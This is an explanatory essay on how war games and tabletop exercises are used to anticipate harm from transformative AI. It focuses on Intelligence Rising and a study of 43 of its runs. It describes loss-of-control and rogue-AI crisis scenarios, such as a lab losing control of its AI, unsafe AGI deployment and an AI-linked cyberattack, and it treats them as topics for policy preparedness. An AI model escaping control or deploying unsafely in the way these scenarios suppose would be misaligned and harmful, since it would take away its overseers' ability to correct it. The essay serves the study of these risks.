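# Using War Games to Predict and Prevent Harm from Transformative AI

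## What an AI war game is

A war game is a structured exercise in which people play opposing or different roles and make decisions that affect what happens next. Armies have used war games for about two centuries. Researchers began running them about artificial intelligence in 2017, and think tanks, governments and AI companies later did the same. They do this mostly to learn how AI development could go wrong and which decisions along the way would matter. They hope that people who have faced a danger in a game can avoid it in reality.

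In one of these games, held in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Games of this kind ran in turns that each covered a year or two. The players bargained, made secret moves and announced public ones, and then the facilitator, who ran the game, told them how the world had changed. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1%, though most people were content because the state paid everyone a basic income. Several sources had confirmed to the New York Times that an artificial general intelligence existed, meaning an AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) notes that the facilitator determined both the pace of technology and the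 effects of the presidents' moves. The unemployment figure was therefore the facilitator's judgment about the results of the players' moves, not an economist's estimate.

### The main terms

Definitions of a war game differ more in wording than in substance. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* requires players who make decisions, friction that makes those decisions hard (an adversary, scarce money, missing information), and consequences that the players must deal with. The political scientists Erik Lin-Greenberg, Reid Pauly and Jacquelyn Schneider list human players, an immersive scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from what the players do. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that a game about a natural disaster or a business negotiation could meet their definition without any war in it. Both definitions require people. If software makes all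 the decisions, the NATO handbook classes the result as computer analysis, but this distinction has become harder to maintain now that language models can act as players.

Adjudication means deciding what the players' actions achieve. Suppose the player who runs an AI company orders a secret crash programme. An umpire can rule from experience on whether it succeeds, or the players can argue until they agree on the odds. A computer model, a table of past results or a fixed rule can also determine the outcome. The NATO handbook describes all of these methods and places games on a scale from rigid, where rules or simulations settle everything, to free. The seminar, a guided discussion in which nobody formally rules on anything, is at the free end.

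The handbook also separates two jobs that AI games often give to one person. The facilitator keeps time and explains the rules, while the adjudicator rules on the moves. In the early AI role-plays the facilitator did both, and Avin and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes depended heavily on that person's picture of how the world works. They tried to keep that picture accurate by following AI research closely and by asking players afterwards which rulings they disputed. Tecott, who teaches at the US Naval War College, warns that adjudicators in general work fast, out of sight and with aims of their own, and sometimes steer a game in the direction they want. Readers of a game's results therefore need to know who ruled on the moves and how.

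A tabletop exercise is a war game run as a discussion of a scenario, usually in a few hours and with simple rules. Emergency planners use the term more loosely. The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, applies it to any "facilitated discussion of a scripted scenario" that draws on an organisation's existing plans, with the facilitator adding updates during the discussion. Such an exercise is barely a war game if the participants' decisions don't affect how the scenario unfolds.

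Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the largest earlier technologies did, such as farming or the steam engine. The definition depends on the AI's effects, not on how it works or whether it resembles a human mind. *Intelligence Rising*, a guide by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) to the game of that name, uses a stronger term, "radically transformative AI", for AI that could cause practically irreversible change. The change would have to be broad enough to affect most important aspects of life, and extreme enough to alter how people measure progress or to reverse trends that had seemed permanent.

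### Scenarios, forecasts and game theory

In a written scenario, the author chooses what everyone does. *AI 2027*, a 2025 narrative of rapid AI progress, has two endings. In the war game developed from it, the AI's abilities still advance at the narrative's pace, but players decide how governments and companies respond and may reach an ending that nobody wrote. Steven Adler, who played the AI system in one run (one playing of a game with one group), describes this setup in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*.

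A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and later events can prove it right or wrong. A single run of a war game yields neither a date nor a probability. If four groups out of five end in a war over Taiwan, the result describes how those five groups played. The NATO handbook states that war games are not predictive. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford that keeps an archive of games, agrees that they do not predict what will happen in a crisis, but says they can show why and how an outcome came about.

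Not everyone accepts this modest position. Avin and colleagues include predicting "a possible future" in their definition of a role-play game. Tecott makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that someone who learns from a game what causes people to behave in a certain way should be better at predicting that behaviour, at least probabilistically. On this view, repeating a well-designed game many times should shift a researcher's estimates. The logic seems right, but the argument's strength depends on whether players behave as the real decision-makers would. Researchers have tested this by comparing role-played decisions with real ones.

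RAND's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of mathematical models of conflict and cooperation between intelligent, rational decision-makers. Suppose two AI companies each choose between testing a new model for another year and releasing it now. If both test, each earns 3. If both release, each earns 2. If only one releases, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Releasing earns a company more whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, 2 instead of 1 if the rival releases), so both release and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested.

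In a mathematical model, the modeller fixes the options and payoffs beforehand and calculates the conclusion from them. In a war game, a player might call a rival company and propose mutual inspections, tip off a senator, or try to buy the rival. That freedom is useful when nobody can list the options in advance. Avin and colleagues borrow three conditions for a useful role-play from the policy scholar Edward Parson: the outcome depends on the interacting decisions of several parties, the choices open to them are unclear, and many large organisations may have to work together. The development of advanced AI meets all three. The drawback of this freedom is that no two war games turn out alike, whereas anyone can check a model's arithmetic and get the same answer.

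### Three formats and their costs

The easiest format to run is the short decision game. A player reads a brief account of a situation, has a few minutes to decide, and then defends the decision to a group. The US Marine Corps has long taught tactics this way. According to *Wargaming in PME*, a history of war games in professional military education, these tactical decision games were easy to set up and became the technique Marine instructors used most. A game needs only a page of text and a competent discussion leader, so an organisation can run dozens. The games give players practice and quickly show their first instincts. But there is usually no second turn, so players seldom have to face the consequences of a bad choice.

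Tabletop exercises take each participant about half a day. A standard session of Intelligence Rising, the best-known AI game, lasts around four hours with four to twelve players. Each round represents two years, so a group can get from the present well into the 2030s. Preparation can add to this time. In some of the early Cambridge games, the facilitator first met each player alone for 15 to 30 minutes to work out the role. The organisers get several rounds of move and response, a record of where the participants disagreed, and often a list of things that nobody in the room knew how to do. Players' knowledge limits what the organisers can learn. Avin and colleagues found that many people have some idea of what an American president can do, but far fewer know what the head of an AI laboratory can do.

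A full-scale game lasts several days and puts teams in separate rooms, where they must deal with one another through messages, meetings and rumours. The length leaves time for plans to fail and alliances to shift. The NATO handbook recommends a facilitator and at least one or two analysts for each team, plus adjudicators, a director and an event manager, so a four-team game needs at least eleven staff. Designers also play the game through several times beforehand to find its faults. Because full-scale games are expensive, organisers seldom repeat them and may never learn whether different players would have done the same. Most of the prominent AI games have instead been tabletop exercises.

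### What a game is for

The conclusions people can draw from a game depend on its designers' purpose. In *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020), Ellie Bartels, a game designer at RAND, an American research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, distinguished four purposes for policy games.

Some games explore a system by having experts play out how they think the parts of a problem connect, such as what the theft of a leading AI model would set off among its maker, the intelligence agencies and rival states. These games can support a claim about which links deserve study, but not about how likely any of them is. Other games compare conditions. The organisers run the same scenario with one thing changed, perhaps with and without a hotline between Washington and Beijing, and look for a difference in what players do. These games can support a claim about cause,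 but only over many runs, since two groups of people will behave differently even under the same conditions.

Bartels's third purpose is finding new options. Players under pressure may think of a response that no one had planned. A single run is enough to show that somebody can think of it, but not that it would work. The fourth purpose is evaluating players, which means judging their decisions, or the plan they brought, against a standard. A fire service can do this because it knows what a well-fought fire looks like. Nobody has yet managed a crisis over transformative AI, so the standard in a game about one is partly a guess.

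What a war game produces also depends on the question its sponsor asks the designers. *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, which the defence magazine War on the Rocks published as advice for officials, explains that broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while narrow ones more often produce specific hypotheses. Both require further work, so the NATO handbook puts war games near the start of a line of research and advises against ending with one.

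War games can also be used to teach. The handbook distinguishes learning games, in which players gain experience by making decisions, from analytic games, in which somebody else gains information from the players. Tecott observes that a designer who wants students to leave with a healthier fear of nuclear escalation may build a different game from a scholar who wants to measure the risk of it, and that a teacher acting as umpire may weight the results to bring out the lesson. Many AI games try to serve both purposes. The first aim that CSER gives for Intelligence Rising is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to officials, company staff and students, and the third is to study how those people reason. If players of a game with that first aim repeatedly end up in disaster, the design may be part of the reason.

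### From Kriegsspiel to AI companies

The modern war game originated in Prussia. Avin and colleagues trace its development to the late eighteenth century, and *Kriegsspiel* (German for "war game") followed in the nineteenth. *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us* (2021), from the German defence institute GIDS, explains that war games were appealing because officers could study how battles unfold without the human and material losses of fighting them. Two teams moved their forces over a defined territory. By the late 1800s, the writer Spenser Wilkinson was urging the British army to adopt the method.

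After 1945, war games expanded from troop movements to diplomacy and nuclear escalation. RAND has made tabletop war games for Pentagon policymakers since the 1950s, as The Washington Times (2020) recounts, and the people who wrote the 2018 US National Defense Strategy played one of them about 30 times. War games suited the study of nuclear war because there had never been a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Tecott advises scholars to use war games where real data is scarce, not where it is plentiful. Real data on transformative AI is scarce, much as it was for nuclear war then.

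In 2017 Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER in Cambridge, visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI, which by CSER's account "did not end well". He started running free-form games himself, and within about two years he and his collaborators had held more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of ways to study the future of AI that led to the game and later appeared in book form, found more than enough novels and films about AI but only a few key expert surveys. At the time, he knew of no war games or similar workshops on AI's long-term future. The Cambridge game then acquired fixed roles, dice and the name Intelligence Rising, and in 2022 a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over its development.

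Think tanks were the next to run AI war games. In a RAND series called Day After AGI, participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and must recommend a response to an AI crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise based on ambiguous intelligence that a laboratory may have lost control of its AI. Within government, CISA held a tabletop exercise with industry in June 2024 on security incidents involving AI, a narrower subject than transformative AI. People working far from defence policy have also used the method. In September 2025, nineteen leaders of the animal-welfare movement played a game in Warsaw to test whether their campaigning would survive the arrival of advanced AI, as *AGI Animals Wargame* reports. A live game in Berkeley, The Endgame,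 had roles for about 40 players, according to *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*.

By October 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems were rehearsing too. The news site Axios broke the story in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). According to a summary of that story, *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026), leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had been working out responses to imagined events such as a massive cyberattack carried out with their products, or a political revolt after a catastrophe that their models had triggered. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams talk through a range of scenarios, and said it does not regard those scenarios as inevitable. As OpenAI describes them, these are tabletop exercises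 in CISA's loose sense, but it is unclear whether any participant plays the angry public. The scenarios Wilkins lists begin after the harm has happened.

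## The argument from simulated futures to prevented harms

Rehearsing its response to a catastrophe can only help a company limit the damage. Several things have to be true for a game to prevent the catastrophe by letting people learn from what Avin and colleagues call "simulated" mistakes.

### What has to be true

First, the danger has to meet Parson's conditions for a useful role-play, above all that the outcome depends on parties who react to one another. If it depended only on how fast computer chips improve, extrapolating the trend would predict it better than a role-play would. Avin and colleagues add two conditions from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, that large changes are likely and that the decision-makers are in conflict. Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, explained why extrapolation fails in such cases. It works while a system is mostly inert, few factors matter, the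 connections between them are few and familiar, and nothing unexpected arrives from outside. For example, the price of using an AI model may follow a trend for years, but a government's reaction to that model probably won't.

The game also has to show people something they wouldn't have found by thinking. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic argument for this in a 1987 essay, which the blog post *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. Schelling granted that games motivate people and let them try out policies they wouldn't yet propose seriously, but he thought neither property led to insights that analysis couldn't reach in principle. He argued that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", but an opponent in a game can do one of those things.

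This is true almost by definition, but it shows only that one person needs other people, and a committee supplies those too. Parson (1996), in *How Should We Study Global Environmental Problems?*, gives a reason to prefer the game. Official expert panels tend to stay with the options already on the agenda, because any new one may offend some member of the body that receives the report. In a game, people with opposed aims decide separately, and nobody has to defend the result as official advice. But if everyone in the room has the same blind spot, the game won't reveal it.

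Finally, the lesson has to reach someone with power in time to be useful, which may mean during a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) argues that the possible effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are so large, and their form so uncertain, that US policy will probably develop mainly through crises rather than be made in advance. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) gives historical examples that support this view. The September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest consequences.

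The examples are all crises that took governments by surprise. A danger that officials foresaw and prevented would not be among them, so the list can't show how often planning ahead succeeds. RAND's premise also weakens the case for prevention. If governments act only once a crisis has begun, a game can't prevent the first crisis, though it may keep that crisis from getting worse. Researchers had much the same hope for games during the Cold War. *A Design for War Prevention Games* (Kahan, Jones and Darilek, 1985) describes a game based on a model of how crises between the superpowers turn into wars.

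### Four routes to prevention

A game could help prevent harm by forecasting what rivals will do, uncovering a path or an option that nobody had considered, showing what to prepare, or changing the people who play. Some of these uses require much more accurate predictions than others.

Games need to be most accurate when they are used to forecast what rivals will do. Parson calls this problem "strategic uncertainty". Nobody can work out the effect of an American carbon tax, for example, without considering how the oil-exporting countries would respond. Similarly, the effect of an American law that slowed AI training would depend on what Chinese companies did next. A government that relies on a game for such forecasts needs the players to choose as the real party would, more reliably than its own experts can guess. If players representing Beijing accept inspections and the real Beijing refuses,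 a plan based on the game may be worse than no plan. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which groups that acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in someone else's position.

Players can discover useful facts even if the game's scenario never happens. Parson retells a story of Schelling's about a military game in which the Soviet Union invaded northern Iran. One planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as people had thought, because households cooked with kerosene and aircraft could burn it. In a 1990 simulation of a planned internal market in Britain's National Health Service, the new purchasers of care ran short of money and pressed hospitals to lower quality. The organisers learned that measures of quality would have to be agreed beforehand. Players may also discover a remedy. RAND's *A focus on gaming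 for research* traces the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a 1961 game.

A discovery made in a game only has to be possible, as long as someone can check it outside the game. It is easy to count kerosene, but much harder to check whether an AI company would hide a dangerous test result from its own board. *Wargaming AGI Development*, a forum post in favour of such games, concedes that they would have no predictive power at this stage. It proposes using them to produce concrete situations against which people can compare their theories, especially situations in which several factors interact. For this reason, players in the early Cambridge games were supposed to make about one action in ten something they gave only a 10% chance of happening. A run with three such moves may still contain a useful idea, even though the players would have given that combination at most one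 chance in a thousand if the moves were independent.

A war game has to be only moderately accurate to help with preparing capabilities and playbooks (plans written in advance for a particular kind of crisis). The organisers must get the type of crisis roughly right, but they don't need its date or its culprit. Players in the simulated crisis find that they need things they don't have, and the organisers record what those were. A 1964 RAND memorandum recommended crisis games as a way for military planners to anticipate what decision-makers would need. gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* reports a Chatham House argument from March 2026 that governments can act decisively in a crisis only if effective policies are ready beforehand.

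A war game might change how its players think even if it isn't accurate. *Wargaming AGI Development* quotes a teacher whose students played the Peloponnesian War. Four of the five teams playing Athens attacked Syracuse, although they all knew that the real attack had ended in disaster. They attacked because they feared losing their grain from the Black Sea, and there was plenty of wheat near Syracuse. The students learned why sensible people might make this mistake, which is useful to anyone who may face a similar temptation.

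But players can learn something false just as vividly. Parson mentions a US Air Force game whose director concluded that America could use nuclear weapons selectively to force concessions from the Soviet Union without starting a general nuclear war. In *What Can You Learn from a Game?*, a chapter summarised in the blog post *Parson* (2007), he found that most of the value of games so far had come from prompting creative ideas. He also doubted that games could teach decision-makers the essence of a complex problem, since the design would have to contain something true, important and lasting that the players didn't already understand better than the designers. This route therefore depends on the designers being right about how the world works, even though it doesn't require them to forecast particular events.

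### Preparedness and prediction

Rich Girven writes that the goal of RAND's Day After exercises "is not prediction but preparedness." *AI 2027*, which drew partly on war games, instead aims for "predictive accuracy."

RAND's position has considerable merit. It takes no probability estimate to see that officials have no agreed way to shut down a compromised power system. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, players who didn't know who was behind a massive cyberattack looked for no-regret actions, which are worth taking whichever explanation turns out to be true. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that an attacker might control. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* extends the idea to investments that would benefit society whether or not a new risk appears.

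Still, someone has to choose which crisis to simulate. Smith and colleagues say they chose loss of control over AI because people often describe the risk as potentially very large, although it is unclear how it would come about. The choice also rests on a judgement that loss of control is likely enough to justify an afternoon of officials' time, since an asteroid could destroy a continent and RAND doesn't use this series to rehearse for one. Smith and colleagues do call the potential for AGI "technically credible". The choice of crisis also affects what people prepare. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) used a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. That scenario could lead officials to prepare vaccine factories, which wouldn't help against rogue software in the electricity grid.

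CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios that its researchers chose for plausibility and variety, and recommends testing policies against all of them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a workshop involving Canada's Privy Council Office, concludes that governments must prepare for a "full range" of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Preparing for several futures avoids relying on one forecast, but a government with a limited budget must still decide which futures to include and how much to spend on each.

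No-regret actions don't remove the problem either. Isolating a data centre may be right whoever attacked it, but it still cuts off every hospital and bank that uses the centre. RAND's claim therefore holds for a single run, which can be valuable even if nothing like it ever happens, but not for a whole programme of preparation, which needs at least a rough ranking of crises by likelihood.

### What a warning is worth

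Some invented numbers show how the parts of the argument fit together. Let *p* be the chance of a certain harm if nobody runs a game, and *d* the chance that players find the path by which it would happen. Let *a* be the chance that someone acts on the finding who wouldn't have acted otherwise, and *e* the share of the risk that the action removes. Then:

harm avoided = *p* × *d* × *a* × *e* = 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.004

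The risk falls by 0.4 percentage points, from 10% to 9.6%. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $4 billion on average, far more than a tabletop exercise costs.

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the benefit, but some have more room to improve than others. The benefit would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 points if the players always found the path, to 1 point if the action were completely effective, and to 2 points if someone always acted on the finding. In this example, getting people to act matters most. Better scenarios and better-informed players raise the chance of finding the path, which has the least room to improve. Even an accurate game prevents no harm if nobody acts on it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes American games of the 1960s that predicted a long war in Vietnam but did not change strategy.

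Organisers don't control *p*, but they can choose which harm to study, and studying a harm that is twice as likely gives twice the benefit. This is another reason preparation requires some judgement of likelihood.

The calculation so far leaves out false alarms. Players may find a frightening path to harm even when no harm is coming. Suppose they produce the same warning in half of those cases, and officials again act on it one time in five. The chance of needless action is 0.90 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09, while the chance of action against a real danger is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. Nine in ten actions would therefore respond to false alarms. The total chance of action is 0.10, so an action that costs $60 billion has an expected cost of $6 billion, more than the expected saving of $4 billion. The action is worthwhile only if it costs less than $40 billion.

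Now suppose that a better game gives false warnings only one time in ten. The chance of needless action drops to 0.018, the total chance of action drops to 0.028, and the limit rises to about $143 billion. A more accurate game can therefore justify a more expensive response. A game needs very little accuracy to justify a telephone line to Beijing, but a great deal to justify stopping AI training for a year.

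Studying possible futures can do harm as well as cost money. Parson cites worst-case estimates of British air casualties that gravely damaged morale when they became public. He also warns that the vividness of a game makes people too confident in its lessons, which would make them more willing to act on both true and false warnings. And *e* can be negative. If anyone had followed the Air Force director's conclusion about nuclear weapons, the game would have increased the danger.

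### Scoring a warning that people heeded

A person who warns about AI wants the warning to turn out wrong, so it can't be checked as simply as a weather forecast, which has no effect on the weather. In *Cautionary tales and a ray of hope*, Wood (2024) hopes that all but one of its four fictional accounts of the arrival of AGI will turn out to be "self-blocking prophecies". These are more commonly called self-defeating forecasts, which fail because people believe them.

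If officials heed a warning and no harm follows, their action may have prevented it, or there may never have been any danger. In the invented example with the less accurate game, the probability that officials act and see no harm is 0.094, which includes only a 0.004 probability that their action prevented harm. So when officials act and no harm follows, there is only about a 4% chance that they prevented any. Neither the officials nor anyone judging the game by its record could tell the two cases apart from the outcome alone.

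The record is also skewed, because a harm can confirm a warning only if people ignored the warning or responded badly. The famous successes of war games will therefore mostly be warnings that failed to prevent harm. Parson accepts that no formal test can validate the results of these exercises, and proposes judging them by whether researchers and practitioners find them persuasive and useful. That seems reasonable for a game that produces ideas, but their approval is weak evidence that a game prevented anything, particularly as Parson also observes that any skilfully run exercise will be vivid and engaging.

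Conditional forecasts, which are predictions of what will happen if a certain condholds, partly solve the problem. For example, players might predict a 30% chance of a serious accident by 2030 if AI companies adopt no outside testing by 2028. If the companies do adopt testing, the forecast isn't scored. Suppose the players make twenty such forecasts on different subjects, each at 30%, and officials act on ten of them. Accidents should then occur in about three of the ten cases where officials did not act. If they do, there is some reason to trust the other ten forecasts as well.

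Ten ignored warnings give only limited evidence about how reliable the other warnings were. The sample is small, and officials probably act on the most convincing warnings, so the ignored ones may be a poor guide to the rest. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, there is no series of cases to check. Organisers can get a little further by asking players to forecast the early steps on a dangerous path, such as whether a rival company will refuse a proposal for joint testing. These forecasts can be checked within months, often before anyone has acted on the main warning, but a player who is right about the refusal may still be wrong about the disaster.

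## Open-ended games of the AI race: Intelligence Rising

A war game can teach its organisers something new only if the result comes from the players rather than the rules. Intelligence Rising, the Cambridge game about a race to build advanced AI, is a good case for checking this because its designers have described the main rules and there is a published study of its results. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) reports observations from 43 runs.

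### How the game works

Two of the four teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. By 2025 the companies could also be OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to *Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025). Other actors, such as the European Union and voters, appear mainly in the facilitator's narration. The designers tried other teams in the early free-form games, but found that teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor govern it directly had little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

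A game has four to six rounds, each covering two years and taking about half an hour to play. In each round, the teams negotiate, and then each commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together.

Each team gets two policy actions a round, which the players make up themselves. They might pass a law, bribe a rival's engineers or blockade an island. A government that uses both actions on trade has to neglect something else. One action must be public, but the other can be secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it privately.

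The team also divides its "AI talent", which includes data and computing power as well as researchers, among research projects. The projects lie on a technology tree, a chart on which each advance opens up later ones. In the online version, which the designers began testing in 2020, the tree has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The fourth level leads to radically transformative AI in one of two forms. It can be AGI, which in the game means a single system that pursues goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of narrower systems that together can do most intellectual work.

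Each team has four numbers for what it can do besides research: soft power for persuading people, hard power for military action, cyber power for hacking and defending against it, and budget. Research raises these numbers. In the players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a general language model adds a point of talent, a product that completes text adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. A team that does well in research therefore becomes more capable in other areas and can also do more research.

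New technology also brings "concerns", which are harmful side effects that the designers wrote in advance. Players can use their actions to deal with a concern. If they don't, global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, tends to fall.

A team can win by holding a three-point lead in one of the four resources for a full turn, or by safely developing transformative AI. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if someone develops transformative AI without enough safety measures.

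### An invented turn

Suppose it is the third round and stability is 5. During the negotiations, Alphabet's chief executive assures the American president that safety comes first and asks for more visas for foreign researchers. The teams then write down their moves.

| Team | First action (public) | Second action | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Grant the visas | Public: campaign for re-election | 1 on a safety technology |
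| China | Propose a ban on autonomous weapons | Secret: steal Alphabet's research | 1 on a safety technology |
| Alphabet | Found a safety institute with the US government | Secret: hire engineers away from Tencent | 4, in secret, on the next level of language AI |
| Tencent | Recruit students through its video games | Public: lobby for cheaper electricity | 3 on software that automates office work |

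The facilitator settles uncertain moves with six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. Alphabet rolls one die for each of its four units of talent, gets 2, 3, 5 and 6, and reaches the next level. If one success is enough, it had an 80% chance. China rolls three dice for the theft, which gives it a 70% chance, and gets 1, 4 and 5. It now has a copy of Alphabet's breakthrough, and only the facilitator and the Chinese team know this.

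Tencent's software also succeeds, which earns the company a point of budget but raises a concern about unemployment. Nobody has an action left to deal with the concern, so the facilitator lowers stability to 4. When the next round opens, the American players know that Alphabet has founded a safety institute, but not that Alphabet put all its talent into a more powerful model or that China has the model as well. They will probably spend one of their two actions on unemployment.

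A few rounds later, a team reaches the fourth level. In almost all games, the facilitator then asks whether the team wants to deploy its system or wait. If it deploys, a die roll decides whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds, and a war worsens them by destroying data centres and dispersing talent. Facilitators differed in how they determined whether a system was safe.

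### The evidence from 43 runs

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied almost 200 hours of games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher facilitated the games, sometimes together.

Most of the evidence is what these three remember. Facilitators were supposed to record the main events on a form after each game, but forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also written client reports for about a quarter of the games. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any games, gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each then listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours recur, and how running the game had changed their own views. Saeri then led a session in which the three sorted their notes into clusters. The notes on recurring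 storylines formed twelve clusters.

The three wrote their lists separately, so one person's memories couldn't steer the others' while they wrote. But they acknowledge that they had been swapping lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. They also designed the game, ruled on the moves and wrote the paper, and clients paid for about half of the games. Facilitators had a form for ranking how strongly each of eleven themes had featured, which could have produced some counts for the 17 games, but the study contains none. It mostly describes patterns as occurring in "most games", "quite a few games" or "a handful", and a reader can't tell whether "quite a few" means eight or twenty.

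The players came largely from circles already worried about AI. Groups usually heard of the game by word of mouth. They included seven university courses, seven think tanks or charities and four AI companies. Another five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement whose members tend to take AI risks seriously. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. The list of clients has no category for governments, although Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) counts government AI policy teams among the charity's clients. The study therefore mostly records how students, researchers and campaigners think presidents and chief executives would behave.

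### What the designers built in

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the rules relevant to each cluster, so readers can ask how much of a pattern the players could have avoided.

The study reports that the survival of humanity came down to dice in virtually all the races, "something that we should all find unacceptable". Even when the teams had agreed to slow down and nobody had cheated, the facilitator typically still rolled a die at the end. The roll is a reasonable way to represent doubt about whether safety research has worked, but the designers chose to include it, so the number of games that ended in catastrophe is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

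The rules also make several winners more dangerous than one. More than one team often developed transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and the story ended badly if any system was unsafe. If safety research has given each team an 80% chance of a safe system, the chance of a good outcome is 80% with one team, 64% with two and 51% with three. The same calculation would hold outside the game if the risks were independent. Teams finished together so often partly because of the rules, since a public breakthrough is open to everyone and the facilitator sometimes announced that someone outside the game had made the same discovery.

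Companies got ahead of governments for a similar reason. The designers say they built the game so that, unless governments regulate or plan ahead, companies race ahead and create concerns that governments must deal with. They also made technology advance faster than their own median estimates, and told players so in every debrief. Avin and colleagues explained in 2020 that the faster pace made the game more engaging and kept the politics recognisable, since nobody can realistically play a president in 2100. The designers later found the game's pace closer to reality than they had expected, but the game itself can't be evidence that AI will advance quickly.

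Still, government players could have acted early, but mostly they didn't. Several times in one game, companies developed something, a concern appeared, and the government then responded. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were automating large numbers of jobs or closing in on transformative AI. Those who did take strong action on safety early sometimes lost focus in later turns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments need outside experts early, because the players struggled to invent effective regulation. That may be right, but the players' lack of ideas is weak evidence about ministries, because these teams usually had two or three people and half an hour, while a real government has thousands of officials to draft its regulations.

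The designers also influenced the study's findings about cooperation, though less obviously. Cooperation usually came about when a government nationalised a company or formed a partnership with it, and the study concludes that nationalisation gave players the best chance of a good ending. China nationalised companies easily, while an American government that tried had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress and lawsuits by the company. These rulings seem plausible, but they come from the facilitators' understanding of the two countries. Nationalising a company also leaves one fewer independent team to persuade, so it is bound to make coordination easier within the game. A real nationalisation might drive away the engineers who understand the system, but that would happen in the game only if the facilitator thought of it. The study recommends that governments prepare for nationalisation.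 The games give them a reason to examine the option, but very little evidence that it would work.

Every second turn, the facilitator decides the American presidential election by rolling dice, adjusting for circumstances such as unrest over unemployment. When power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, agreements with other countries often collapsed. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States", and that this was already happening. The players choose what the new president does, and the study acknowledges that the effect of a change of power depended on how they portrayed the president. Even American players were bad at switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

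### What the players chose

In the games, companies spent much of their negotiating time telling governments how important safety was, while putting most of their talent into making AI more powerful. Near the end, they either rushed to fill the gaps in their safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. No team that had developed transformative AI chose to delay deploying it because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

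No rule forced the players to do this. The most obvious bias in the sample is toward people who worry about AI, and they should be the most likely to wait. Avin and colleagues had seen similar behavior in earlier versions, where players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology as hard as they could, even after previous advances had proved dangerous.

There are two other explanations. People who worry about AI often believe that AI companies are reckless, so they may have played the companies as they imagine them. The end of the game also encouraged them to gamble, because a rival could win within minutes if they waited, and there were no further turns in which they could suffer for deploying an unsafe system. Games with staff from AI companies might help show which explanation is right. Four of the 43 games had AI companies as clients, but the study doesn't report their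 results separately.

In some games, players paused development before anyone had reached the final level, which left time to check that the technology was safe and frequently led to better endings. The designers think these pauses may be less realistic. In almost every game someone advocated for safety, out of conviction or to gain soft power, but one advocate was not enough to secure a good result.

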